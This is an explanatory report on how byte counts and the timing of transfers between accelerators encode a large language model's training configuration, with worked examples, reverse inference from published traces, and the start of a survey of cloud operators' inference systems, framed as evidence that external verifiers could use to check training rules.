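# What traffic between accelerators reveals about how an AI model is trained

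## What do accelerators send each other during training, and where can it be observed?

Training a large AI model means running one computation on thousands of accelerators at once. Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *Charon* (2026), a ByteDance paper on simulating such runs, reports that training Llama 3 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion parameters, took more than 30 million GPU-hours on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Each accelerator in such a run holds only part of the model or part of the data, so the accelerators must exchange intermediate results throughout.

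Accelerators exchange data in a pattern that repeats with every training step and follows from how the developer has divided the work. An observer who knows only how many bytes passed between which chips, and when, can therefore learn something about the run without reading any of the data. Developers may regard this as a leak, but it may also provide evidence for a verifier, a party that checks from outside whether a developer follows a rule on AI training. How much this matters to either depends first on what the chips send and who can observe it.

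### One step of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks consist mainly of multiplications by large matrices, whose entries are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token.

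Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides a training step on a single GPU into three parts. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers from first to last. Each layer produces activations, the intermediate results that the next layer takes as input. At the end, the GPU computes a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions were from the actual text. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters.

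Training creates traffic between chips because large models do not fit on one chip. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's training library, puts the memory needed to train Llama 405B at about 810 GB for the parameters, 1,620 GB for gradients, 4,860 GB for the optimizer's records and 5,575 GB for activations. The total of roughly 12,900 GB would fill about 160 H100s with 80 GB each, and a developer who wants to finish within months needs far more chips.

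### Dividing the data

*Megatron-LM* (2019) distinguishes two ways to spread training over many accelerators, splitting the batch and splitting the model. In the first, called data parallelism (DP), every accelerator holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text, so the forward pass needs no communication. In the backward pass, each accelerator computes its own gradients, and the accelerators have to combine them before the update to keep the copies identical.

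They do this with an all-reduce, one of several collective operations, or exchanges in which every accelerator in a group takes part. Suppose accelerator A holds the list (1, 2, 3, 4), B holds (10, 20, 30, 40), C holds (100, 200, 300, 400) and D holds (1000, 2000, 3000, 4000). After an all-reduce that sums the lists, all four hold (1111, 2222, 3333, 4444). *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, points out that computation doesn't have to wait for this exchange, because a chip can send the gradients of one layer while it computes those of the preceding layer in the network.

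Pure data parallelism soon runs out of memory, since every chip stores all the parameters, gradients and optimizer records. At the textbook's figure of 10 bytes per parameter, a TPU v5p with 96 GB can hold a model of at most about 9 billion parameters, not counting activations. Sharded data parallelism removes the duplication. Its two common forms are ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) and FSDP (fully sharded data parallelism). In the full version, each accelerator permanently stores only its own share of the parameters, gradients and optimizer records, and the all-reduce splits into two halves that run at different times.

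NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* notes that an all-reduce is equivalent to a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. The reduce-scatter adds up the accelerators' lists but leaves each accelerator with only one portion of the sum: A ends with 1111, B with 2222, C with 3333 and D with 4444. The all-gather starts from such portions and gives every accelerator the complete list. Under FSDP, the accelerators all-gather a layer's parameters shortly before they need them and discard them afterwards. They gather the parameters again for the backward pass and reduce-scatter the gradients. The forward pass therefore produces traffic too, which it does not under plain data parallelism.

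### Dividing the model

Tensor parallelism (TP) splits the matrices inside each layer. Each accelerator in the group multiplies by its own slice and gets a partial result, and the group must combine these results before the computation can continue. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts four all-reduces per transformer layer, two each for the attention and feed-forward blocks. The textbook describes a variant with an all-gather before each block and a reduce-scatter after it. In both variants, the accelerators send activations rather than parameters, and they mostly have to wait for the data to arrive.

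Pipeline parallelism (PP) assigns consecutive blocks of layers to different accelerators, called stages. It relies on point-to-point sends, in which one accelerator passes data to one other. For example, A sends (1, 2, 3, 4) to B, while C and D take no part. With four stages, A runs the first quarter of the layers and sends its activations to B, which runs the next quarter and sends its own activations to C, and so on to D. In the backward pass, gradients travel the same route in reverse. If the whole batch moved through at once, three of the four stages would be idle at any moment, so developers split it into microbatches, and A starts the second while B works on the first. Some idle time remains at the start and end of each step.

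For long texts, context parallelism (CP) divides the work further by splitting the token sequence into chunks, one for each accelerator. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, so it needs no exchange between chunks. Attention does need one, because tokens in each chunk use keys and values, the intermediate results through which attention reads other tokens, from all the other chunks. The accelerators either collect these with an all-gather or pass them around in a ring, a method called ring attention.

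The remaining collective, the all-to-all, is used in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which replace the feed-forward block in many layers with a set of smaller networks called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts and picks the k with the highest scores (top-k routing). DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each such layer and sends each token to eight of them, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 685 billion parameters. Expert parallelism (EP) places the experts on different accelerators. One all-to-all, the dispatch, sends tokens to the accelerators that hold their chosen experts, and a second, the combine, returns the results.

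In an all-to-all, every accelerator sends a different portion of its data to every other. With the lists above, A keeps its 1 and sends 2 to B, 3 to C and 4 to D. It ends with (1, 10, 100, 1000), the first entry from each list. AMD's *Collective Communication Functions* defines the operation as NVIDIA does, and both definitions assume portions of equal size. In an MoE layer, the sizes depend on the router's choices, so the traffic can contain information about routing. The Megatron Core library also offers a simple dispatcher, suited to small groups, in which every GPU gathers all tokens and picks out those for its own experts. With this dispatcher, the amounts sent should be the same whatever the router chose.

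Large language models, the focus here, are normally trained with collectives, but some other models are not. ByteDance trains recommendation models with parameter servers, machines that store the parameters while other machines fetch them and push updates back. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting traffic as bursts from many senders to one receiver, quite different from the patterns above.

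### How the groups fit together

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, showed how to combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on 3,072 GPUs, with a model of a trillion parameters. Combinations of this kind are now standard, and they obey a simple rule. For a dense model with these three divisions, the number of accelerators is

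N = TP × PP × DP,

where each factor is the size of the corresponding group. The reason is that the accelerators form a grid. One complete copy of the model consists of PP stages, each stage needs TP accelerators to hold its slices, and there are DP copies. Every accelerator has exactly one position along each of the three axes.

Li and colleagues work through an example with 32 GPUs in four machines: four pipeline stages, one on each machine, with tensor groups of two and data groups of four. Each GPU exchanges data with at most six of the 31 others: one in its tensor group, three in its data group and up to two in neighbouring stages. The first and last stages also have a small extra exchange, which does not raise this maximum. An observer who knew only that the run used 32 GPUs could not work out this arrangement, because there are 21 ways to write 32 as an ordered product of three factors,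 though many of them would be poor choices in practice.

Context parallelism adds a fourth factor. FSDP adds none, because it shards the model across the existing data-parallel group. Older frameworks form expert-parallel groups within the data-parallel group, so EP cannot exceed DP. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes a newer method, Parallel Folding, which groups the same accelerators one way for attention layers and another way for expert layers. In its example, 256 GPUs serve the attention layers as TP 4 × CP 2 × DP 8 × PP 4 and the expert layers as EP 64 × PP 4. Only the pipeline stages have to be the same for both. A single configuration can therefore produce traffic within two different sets of groups.

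### Two networks, and why most pairs of chips are silent

Accelerators in a cluster are connected by two networks. The scale-up network joins the chips inside one server or rack with very fast links, most commonly NVIDIA's NVLink, which connects eight GPUs in an H100 server and 72 in a GB200 NVL72 rack. The scale-out network joins servers or racks through network cards and switches, and runs on InfiniBand or Ethernet. Bandwidth between servers is 5 to 10 times lower than over NVLink, according to the Megatron Core report.

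Because of this difference, developers usually keep each tensor-parallel group within one server or rack. Tensor-parallel exchanges occur in every layer and hold up the computation, so a slow link would leave chips idle many times in each step. Pipeline stages exchange much less data, and data-parallel exchanges can overlap with computation, so both tolerate the slower network.

Not every cluster follows this usual placement. In the 32-GPU example above, the data-parallel groups also sit inside the machines, so the scale-out network carries almost nothing but pipeline traffic. In TPU systems, much of the traffic that would cross InfiniBand in a GPU cluster stays inside a pod. Slides shown at Hot Chips in 2020 describe a TPU network as a mesh or torus in which each chip links directly only to its neighbours, and a current TPU v5p pod joins 8,960 chips.

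GPU clusters often use rail-optimised wiring for the outer network. If the GPUs in every server are numbered from 1 to 8, all the GPUs numbered 1 connect to one set of switches, all those numbered 2 to another, and so on. Each set forms a rail. A message from GPU 1 in one server to GPU 1 in another crosses only the switches of rail 1. A message from GPU 1 to GPU 2 in another server must also pass through a further layer, the spine switches, to reach rail 2. The wiring suits training because developers can arrange the groups so that almost all traffic between servers stays within a rail.

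Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Rail-only* that over 99% of GPU pairs exchange no data when training GPT models of 146 billion to a trillion parameters on up to 3,072 GPUs. They based this figure on published configurations rather than measured traffic, and it assumes efficient configurations. Li and colleagues recorded traffic from a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. Their maps show the expected structure, with separate blocks for tensor and data groups and thin diagonals for the pipeline.

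Software further reduces the number of accelerator pairs that exchange data. Programs usually leave the transfers to a collective library, which on NVIDIA hardware is usually NCCL (the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library). *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces how version 2.19.1 carries out an all-reduce. In its ring method with four GPUs, each GPU cuts its data into four segments and sends one to the next GPU in the circle. The receiver adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. Once each GPU holds one fully summed segment, the segments travel round the circle again without further arithmetic. Every GPU sends six times in all, each time to the same neighbour. A data-parallel group of 100 GPUs contains 4,950 pairs, but a single ring uses only 100 of them. NCCL lays out its rings and trees when a group first forms and reuses them for later operations, which makes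 the traffic more regular.

The same all-reduce can still produce different traffic patterns. *Snoopie* (2026) presents a profiler that records traffic between GPUs in a server. In its demonstration, all GPUs had nearly equal traffic totals under NCCL's ring method, while the two GPUs at the ends had smaller totals under the tree method, which forms a chain within one server. NCCL chooses between such methods based on message size and hardware. Some NVIDIA networks can also do part of the addition in the switches, which reduces the data that the GPUs send. An observer has to account for these differences when inferring operations from byte counts.

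MoE models are the major exception to this sparseness. If tokens spread evenly over the experts, an all-to-all sends traffic between every pair of GPUs in the expert group. NCCL can keep this traffic within the network's rails. A GPU first sends its data over NVLink to the GPU in its own server with the same number as the destination GPU, and that GPU's network card sends it on. Records from the network between servers then show the forwarding card but not the GPU where the tokens started.

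### Points of observation

What an observer can learn depends on where the traffic is recorded and on the type of record. A byte counter, read at intervals, keeps a running total of the data that passed through a port but doesn't record destinations. A flow record logs the source, destination, start time, duration and size of one transfer, but not its content. A packet tap copies the packets themselves. With enough flow records, an observer can build a traffic matrix, a table of how much data each accelerator sent to each other one over a period. Byte counters give only the table's row and column totals.

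| Observation point | Byte counter | Flow record | Packet tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip | Bytes that one chip sent and received over NVLink, and separately over PCIe | Transfers between named chips, if someone runs a profiler on the server | Nothing; the chip offers no packets to copy |
| NVLink switch | Bytes through each port, which add up to each chip's scale-up total | Pairs of chips within one server or rack | Activations and partial results, largely from tensor parallelism |
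| Network card | Scale-out bytes of one accelerator, where each has its own card | The remote card and the size and time of each transfer | Memory addresses, transfer sizes and the data |
| Network switch | One card's total at ports that face servers; a mixture at ports that face other switches | Pairs of cards across the cluster | The same packets as at the card, for every card on the switch |
| Data-centre uplink | Total traffic in and out of the site | Outside addresses and the amounts exchanged with them | Storage and user traffic; training exchanges only if a run spans sites |

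The GPU's own counters are the best-documented place to observe this traffic. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists separate figures for data sent and received, including headers as well as payload, over NVLink and over PCIe, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server. Scale-out traffic normally crosses PCIe on its way to the network card, so the PCIe figures include it, mixed with other data such as incoming text. An administrator has to enable these metrics before NVIDIA's cluster software can sum them by GPU, workload and server. A related tool, described in NVIDIA's *Feature Overview*, can attach GPU records to a job number. A data centre operator who uses it this way can see how many GPUs a job occupies without examining traffic. Outsiders, and operators whose customers control the servers themselves, have to infer that number.

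At the NVLink switches, NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation v0.9.02-PS Level* describes a service that collects port counters from the GPUs, CPUs and switches of a GB200 NVL72 rack. According to NVIDIA's switch manual, the switches can also stream counter readings to a management program, and this function is on by default. The rack's administrators can read the data, as can anyone they forward it to, since the service can also stream to a cloud database. It is less clear how much information the counters contain, because the documentation names mostly error counters and NVIDIA keeps the full list in a portal for partners. The documentation describes counters and system logs but no flow records for NVLink.

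Network cards in training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data from one machine's memory to another's without the operating system's network software. Ordinary traffic logs on the server will therefore tend to miss it. The card has to keep track of its connections, and Hu and colleagues found that NCCL sets up separate ones for each pair of communicating GPUs, one for the data and one for small messages in which the receiver sends the memory address that is ready. A tap at the card would capture those addresses and, unless the traffic is encrypted, the gradients and activations as well, which is far more than any check on a training rule is likely to need. Whoever administers the server, which may be the operator or a developer who rents whole machines, can generally read the card's counters.

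The operator normally controls the network switches, even when a customer controls the servers. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches lists counters for the packets and bytes entering and leaving each port, and an example in NVIDIA's instructions reads a port every 30 seconds from an administrator's account. The hardware allows more frequent readings, but at that interval a reading may combine several training steps into one number. Many Ethernet switches can also export flow records, often based on a sample of packets. In a rail-optimised cluster, the switch port that faces a server usually serves a single GPU's network card, so even plain counters there separate one accelerator's traffic from another's.

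The uplink is the only one of these places where a party other than the operator and its customer, the telecommunications carrier, routinely handles the traffic. The carrier would learn less there than at any of the other places, because a run that stays inside one site sends none of its collective operations over the uplink. The uplink carries training data in, saved copies of the model out, and traffic from whatever else the site does for its users. If a developer splits one run between distant data centres, however, gradients or activations have to cross the lines between them.

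## How do the size and timing of transfers encode each kind of parallelism?

The traffic from training a dense model depends on the model's size and shape, the batch size, and the sizes of the parallel groups. A developer can use these numbers to calculate, before a run starts, how many bytes each accelerator will send per training step. An observer has to infer the numbers from the bytes, which works better for some than for others because several of them affect the traffic only through their product.

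### The bytes in each exchange

In a ring all-reduce among n accelerators, each one sends an nth of the data 2(n − 1) times. For a buffer of K bytes, each accelerator therefore sends

2(n − 1)/n × K bytes.

Each accelerator sends K bytes in a group of two, 1.75K in a group of eight, and almost 2K in a very large group. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long an all-reduce takes by dividing the same expression by the bandwidth and adding a small delay for each hop, which it treats as negligible in training. Both the size and the duration of an all-reduce thus depend mostly on the size of the buffer and only weakly on the number of accelerators.

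In tensor parallelism, the buffer holds the activations of one microbatch. These are b × s × h values, where b is the number of text sequences in the microbatch, s is their length in tokens, and h is the hidden width, the number of values with which the model represents each token. There are about four such all-reduces per layer and microbatch. With m microbatches, L layers and w bytes per value (two for 16-bit numbers), each accelerator sends in one step

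TP: m × (L/PP) × 4 × 2(TP − 1)/TP × b·s·h × w bytes.

The factor of four depends on whether the accelerators save memory by recomputing activations. Borzyk (2026), in *Understanding LLM Communication*, a master's thesis at Heidelberg University, counts four all-reduces for runs without recomputation. Li and colleagues count six, because their accelerators discard most activations and repeat the forward pass when the backward pass needs them, which also repeats two of the all-reduces.

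Pipeline stages pass on the same b·s·h values, once per microbatch, and gradients of the same size come back. All members of a tensor group hold identical copies of these values after their all-reduce, so Megatron-LM lets each member send only its own share:

PP: m × b·s·h × w / TP bytes in each direction.

Li and colleagues leave out the division by TP, which is correct for software that sends the full copy from every member.

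Data parallelism sends gradients, whose number depends on the model and not on the length of the text. Each accelerator holds P/(TP·PP) of the model's P parameters. It adds up the gradients of all its microbatches locally, and the group combines them once per step:

DP: 2(DP − 1)/DP × P/(TP·PP) × w bytes.

Sharding only the optimizer's records leaves this figure unchanged, because the accelerators replace the all-reduce with a reduce-scatter of gradients and an all-gather of updated parameters, each of which moves half as much data. Borzyk gives an increase of about 50% for full sharding, which gathers the parameters twice and so needs three of these half-sized operations. The increase is much larger when a step has many microbatches and the accelerators discard the parameters after each one, because they then repeat both all-gathers for every microbatch.

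These formulas cover dense models whose GPUs do all the additions. Mixture-of-experts models add all-to-all traffic that also depends on the router, and switches that do some of the additions change the ring factor.

### An example with 512 GPUs

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a hidden width of 8,192, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The developer uses 512 GPUs with TP = PP = DP = 8, one sequence per microbatch, 32 microbatches per step and 16-bit values throughout. Each step processes 8 × 32 × 8,192 tokens, or about 2.1 million.

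One set of activations has 8,192 × 8,192 values, about 67 million, and takes up 134 MB. In a tensor all-reduce among eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times this amount, or 235 MB. Every stage has ten layers, so each GPU takes part in 40 all-reduces per microbatch and 1,280 per step. For data parallelism, each GPU holds 70 billion / 64 = 1.09 billion gradients, which take up 2.19 GB.

| Exchange | Sent per GPU each time | Times per step | Sent per GPU and step |
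|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 235 MB | 1,280 | 300 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism, each direction | 16.8 MB | 32 | 0.54 GB |
| Data parallelism | 3.83 GB | 1 | 3.83 GB |

Tensor parallelism accounts for about 98% of the total. In the usual placement, all tensor-parallel traffic stays on NVLink, and the outer network carries only the traffic in the other two rows.

Full sharding would raise data-parallel traffic from 3.83 to 5.74 GB if the GPUs gathered the parameters only twice per step. If they gathered them twice for each of the 32 microbatches, the traffic would be about 124 GB, even with a single reduce-scatter at the end. An observer could hardly mistake that much traffic for ordinary data parallelism.

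### When the bytes move

The three kinds of traffic also differ in timing. Tensor exchanges recur throughout the computation, pipeline messages come once per microbatch in each direction, and the data-parallel exchange happens once per step, near the end.

We can roughly estimate the timing in this example by assuming that the GPUs reach 40% of the 989 trillion operations per second that Li and colleagues list for their Hopper GPUs, and that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Computation then takes about 4.4 seconds per step. The tensor exchanges add 1.6 seconds at about 1,500 gigabits per second, the rate Li and colleagues measured for all-reduces inside a Hopper server. Each all-reduce lasts a little over a millisecond, with about three milliseconds of computation before the next. An instrument that samples every few microseconds would show traffic rapidly starting and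 stopping, while a counter read once a second would show an almost constant flow.

Pipeline messages are much rarer. A GPU in the middle of the pipeline finishes a microbatch about every 190 milliseconds, and in that time it sends activations to the next stage and gradients to the previous one. Each message takes about a third of a millisecond on a 400-gigabit network card. The data-parallel burst takes nearly 80 milliseconds at the same speed, and longer if the software spreads it over the last backward pass.

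The pipeline's idle time at the start and end of each step contains information of its own. Li and colleagues give its share of the step as

(PP − 1)/(PP − 1 + m),

which is 7/39 or 18% in the example. With this idle time, the whole step lasts a little over seven seconds.

Li and colleagues support this picture with a recording of one GPU's outgoing traffic during a training step of a model with 145 billion parameters, which showed regular periods of sending and silence. A step with m microbatches has 2m repeating blocks, one for each forward and backward pass, and each block contains many tensor exchanges and one pipeline transfer. In their experiments, tensor exchanges took up 10% to 45% of the step, and pipeline and data-parallel exchanges only about 1%. A partner company also gave them records from five unnamed production models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, in which the maximum share of the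 step spent on communication ranged from 20% to 55% across models.

### Running the example backwards

An observer might know the size, time and partner of every transfer by one GPU in the middle of the pipeline, on both networks, but nothing about the configuration.

The observer can find the size of the tensor group, TP, by comparing two transfer sizes. Each tensor all-reduce sends 235 MB and each pipeline message 16.8 MB, a ratio of 14. According to the formulas, this ratio is 2(TP − 1), because b, s, h and the number of bytes per value all cancel, so TP is 8. If the software doesn't split the pipeline transfer, the ratio is 2(TP − 1)/TP instead. The observer can tell the two cases apart because this second ratio is always below 2 and the first never is.

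Once TP is known, the size of the pipeline message gives the number of activations, which is 16.8 MB × 8 / 2 bytes, or about 67 million. This number is b·s·h, and the three factors appear only as a product in the formulas. One sequence of 8,192 tokens therefore produces the same traffic as two sequences of 4,096 tokens. A model half as wide with twice as many tokens per microbatch would also produce the same pipeline and tensor traffic. The calculation assumes 16-bit activations. If they were 8-bit, the same number of bytes would hold twice as many.

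The 32 pipeline messages in each direction suggest 32 microbatches, but an interleaved schedule could produce the same count with fewer. In interleaved schedules, each GPU holds several separate blocks of layers instead of one, and every microbatch passes through it several times. This multiplies the messages and reduces the idle time by roughly the same factor, so 16 microbatches with two blocks per GPU look much like 32 with one. Checking which GPUs exchange messages helps distinguish the two, because interleaving also requires the last stage to send activations back to the first, which turns the chain of stages into a ring.

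The number of tensor all-reduces per microbatch, 40, is the number of layers per stage times the number of all-reduces per layer, which is four without recomputation and six with it. Since 40 isn't divisible by six, the stage must have ten layers with four all-reduces each. A count of 60 would be ambiguous, because it could come from 15 layers without recomputation or ten layers with it. The observer could then use timing to isolate a forward block and count only its all-reduces. A forward pass has two per layer in either case, because recomputation adds all-reduces only to the backward pass.

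A GPU exchanges pipeline data only with neighbouring stages, so an observer needs records from several GPUs to follow the chain and count the stages. With records from just one, the observer can estimate the number of stages from the share of time the GPU is idle. An idle share of 18% with 32 microbatches fits eight stages, which at ten layers each make 80 layers. This estimate is less reliable than counting messages, because GPUs also wait for other reasons, such as slow storage or an uneven split of layers.

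The estimated parameter count depends on the number format of the gradients. Dividing the 3.83 GB data-parallel burst by the ring factor of 1.75 gives 2.19 GB of gradients on each GPU. If the gradients are 16-bit, that is 1.09 billion parameters per GPU and 70 billion in the whole model. Some software combines gradients in 32-bit format, in which case the same burst would imply a 35-billion-parameter model.

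The observer may be able to settle this by combining the clues. A layer of a standard GPT-type transformer has about 12h² parameters. With 80 layers, 70 billion parameters imply a width of about 8,500, and 35 billion imply about 6,000. The product b·s·h is exactly 2 to the power of 26, so h must be a power of two. The power of two nearest to 8,500 is 8,192, which is within 4%, but none is close to 6,000. This favours the larger model and gives a b·s of 8,192 tokens. However, the argument depends on the rule of 12h² parameters per layer, which would not hold if the developer made the feed-forward blocks unusually wide or narrow. It also does not separate b from s.

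The number of GPUs in the run is the hardest figure to infer from one GPU's traffic. Suppose the developer trains the same model on 4,096 GPUs by raising DP from 8 to 64, and leaves the number of microbatches per GPU unchanged. Each GPU's tensor and pipeline traffic stays the same. Its data-parallel traffic rises from 3.83 to 4.31 GB, which adds less than 0.2% to its total. To distinguish the two runs, an observer has to follow the data-parallel ring from GPU to GPU, or count the GPUs whose transfers are synchronized. The observer also needs the number of copies of the model to calculate the batch size, which is that number times the roughly 262,000 tokens each copy processes per step.

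### A measured run, worked in reverse

*Understanding Communication Characteristics of Distributed Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much the same group, lists what one GPU transmitted in a real training step. The GPU belonged to the first pipeline stage of a run that trained a 3-billion-parameter GPT on 32 GPUs, with PP 4, TP 2 and DP 4. Li, Liu and colleagues used the list to confirm that the configuration predicts the traffic. The list can also be used to test the reverse calculation, from traffic to configuration, on real figures rather than ones constructed for the test.

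The list has 680 tensor exchanges of 125 MB, 16 pipeline messages of 125 MB, one gradient exchange of 741 MB, and one exchange of 96 MB between the first and last stages. The 96 MB exchange keeps those two stages' copies of the embedding table identical. The table holds one vector of width h for each token in the vocabulary. All the sizes fit the formulas if MB means 1,048,576 bytes. They are buffer sizes, so an instrument on the network would have measured 1.5 times as much for the gradients, which four GPUs combine. For a tensor group of two GPUs, the amount sent equals the buffer size.

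Tensor and pipeline messages are equal in size, and this ratio of 1 means TP = 2 without splitting. Eight of the 16 pipeline messages are sent and eight are received, so there are eight microbatches, each with 85 tensor exchanges. One of those exchanges probably belongs to the embedding, and the other 84 fit 14 layers with recomputation or 21 without it.

The embedding table resolves the ambiguity. If the values have 16 bits, the two halves of the table together have about 101 million entries. An observer who guessed that the model uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would get a width of about 2,000, which is correct. The gradient exchange covers 388 million parameters, of which about 52 million belong to embeddings. At a width of 2,000 and with TP = 2, each layer puts 24 million parameters on the GPU, so the remaining 336 million make 14 layers. That implies six all-reduces per layer,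 which means recomputation was on, as the paper confirms. Assuming 32-bit values would instead give a width of 1,000 and 28 layers, with three all-reduces per layer, but only four or six are possible.

The width also gives 32,768 tokens per microbatch. The developers used 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, but 16 sequences of 2,048 would have produced the same list. The list also doesn't show that the model had 54 layers in total or that the pipeline had four stages. This was a favourable case, with a standard architecture, a common vocabulary and a clean record that labelled every transfer. A network record would have no labels, so the observer would first have to sort the transfers by size, partner and timing.

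### Other traces, and a trace that seemed to disagree

In their 2025 study, Li and colleagues compared calculated and measured volumes for three larger GPT models, with 39 to 145 billion parameters. The two agreed closely, and tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the traffic. Most of these runs had a data-parallel size of only two because GPUs were scarce, so the study is better evidence for the tensor and pipeline formulas than for data parallelism at scale.

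Borzyk trained small GPT models on four GPUs, using one kind of parallelism at a time, and compared the formulas with the debug log of NCCL, NVIDIA's collective communication library. Data parallelism came within 5% of the prediction, but tensor parallelism produced 2.75 times the predicted volume and 18.7 times the predicted number of all-reduces. Borzyk concludes that Megatron-LM synchronises far more often within each layer than the formulas allow for. If that were true, an observer who used the formulas would overestimate the number of layers several times over.

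The discrepancy seems to come from the calculation instead. The training script in the thesis sets 16 microbatches per step for this run, but Borzyk's volume estimate assumes four, and his count of operations leaves them out. Eight layers with four all-reduces each and 16 microbatches make 512 all-reduces per GPU per step, compared with 599.5 in the log. The remaining 87.5 are about what the embedding and the loss calculation should add, since tensor parallelism splits those too. The volume also agrees after allowing for NCCL logging buffer sizes rather than bytes sent, with 20 GB calculated and 21.5 GB logged per GPU over ten steps.

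The pipeline figures fit even better. Three boundaries between stages, two directions, 16 microbatches and ten steps make 960 messages of 4 MB, or 3.75 GB, which is exactly the volume of sends in the log. With two blocks of layers per GPU, the model had seven boundaries instead of three, and the volume rose in exact proportion to 8.75 GB. The two end stages moved more data than the middle ones, which is odd because they have only one neighbour each. Borzyk attributes this to coordination work, but the embedding table, which only the end stages hold and exchange, is a likelier cause of at least part of the difference.

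His close match for data parallelism, however, is partly luck, because two errors in the calculation cancel. It leaves out the embedding table, which holds a third of this small model's parameters, and it includes a ring factor of 1.5 that the log's figures don't include. With both errors corrected, the formula gives 5.71 GB for all four GPUs, and the log shows 5.72 GB.

Logged sizes can also mislead. When Borzyk sharded the optimizer state, the logged volume fell by 67%, which he describes as an efficiency gain, but a port counter would probably not have shown that fall. The logged reduce-scatters total 1.43 GB, exactly a quarter of the earlier all-reduces, which suggests that the log counts only the quarter of the buffer that each GPU keeps. The log also seems to omit the all-gathers that must return the updated parameters, since the number and volume of logged all-gathers hardly changed.

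A variant of tensor parallelism, called sequence parallelism and recommended in Megatron-LM, replaces each all-reduce with a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. Li and colleagues assume that it produces about the same traffic as the plain form. In Borzyk's log, however, each layer has about four reduce-scatters and six all-gathers per microbatch. An observer would notice the change because each of these operations sends only half as much as an all-reduce. The plain form has the equivalent of eight such operations, so ten means 25% more traffic, which would turn the 300 GB of the 512-GPU example into about 376 GB.

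Borzyk argues that each kind of parallelism has a signature that identifies it reliably from a trace. The operation counts were identical on two types of server, one with NVLink and one without, so they depended on the configuration rather than the hardware. All-reduces dominated both the data-parallel and the tensor-parallel runs, but their frequency distinguished the two, since each GPU made about six per step in the data-parallel run and 600 in the tensor-parallel run. However, each of these runs used only one kind of parallelism, and the log included the name of every operation. In a large run, traffic from several kinds of parallelism overlaps on the same links.

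The location of a transfer doesn't identify its purpose either. In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues trained the same model with the same group sizes but two different placements. One placement ran the pipeline across machines and kept each data-parallel group inside a machine, and the other did the reverse. The resulting maps of traffic between GPUs looked quite different. The formulas for message sizes don't depend on placement, so size and rhythm are safer guides than location.

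### Tools that predict traffic

Engineers already use such formulas to choose a configuration before they rent or reserve the hardware. Li and colleagues extended theirs to predict how long each phase takes, and report about 95% accuracy in most tests on GPT models with 1.5 to 145 billion parameters and three types of GPU. Their program ConfigTuner uses the predictions to look for the fastest configuration, and found some up to 1.36 times as fast as Megatron-LM's. Kundu and colleagues describe a similar model, Optimus, that also covers memory and chip design and can estimate performance on hardware that doesn't exist yet.

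Traffic volume can be predicted more reliably than timing. Li and colleagues calculate the number and size of messages from the model and the configuration alone. To predict durations, they also need measurements of the fraction of its peak speed that a GPU reaches and the bandwidth that a link actually delivers. An observer who doesn't know the hardware well should therefore rely more on message sizes and counts than on durations.

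Network engineers would like to reproduce training traffic so that they can test switches without a training cluster. *Reconstructing LLM Training Workloads* (Vogt, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GPTraffic, a design meant to turn a job description and a network layout into realistic bursts. The prototype generates bursts on a programmable switch at set speeds and intervals, such as 100 gigabits per second for two seconds out of every nine. Deriving the bursts from a training configuration is still future work, so the prototype is not yet evidence that anyone can predict burst timing in this much detail.

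All these tools predict traffic or time from a configuration, but an observer could use one in reverse by trying every plausible configuration and keeping those whose predictions match the observations. The search over group sizes is small, since there are only 55 ways to write 512 as an ordered product of three factors, and the ratio of tensor to pipeline messages leaves only the seven with TP = 8. In theory, the idle share then distinguishes these seven. With 32 microbatches, it is 9% for four stages, 18% for eight and 32% for sixteen. The search cannot distinguish b from s, because all candidates with the same product bs predict the same number of bytes.

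## Can the configuration be recovered from records that network operators already keep?

The reverse calculation for the 512-GPU example assumed a record of every transfer on both networks. Operators rarely have that, but they keep coarser records for finding faults. Cloud providers have a practical reason to work out configurations from these records. Their customers rent GPUs by the hundred and don't disclose how they divide the work, so when a job slows down or stops, the provider has to check whether the network is at fault without knowing which GPUs are supposed to exchange data.

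Two cloud providers published systems in 2025 that infer much of the training configuration from network data. LLMPrism, from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, uses flow records from the network between servers. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba Cloud and Tsinghua University that uses only the throughput of each network card. Both systems run in production, where their purpose is to diagnose faults.

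### Counting the chips in a run

LLMPrism first puts any two GPUs that exchange data in the same cluster. If A sends to B and B sends to C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C never communicate. The few pairs that communicate in a ring are therefore enough to put all its members in one cluster.

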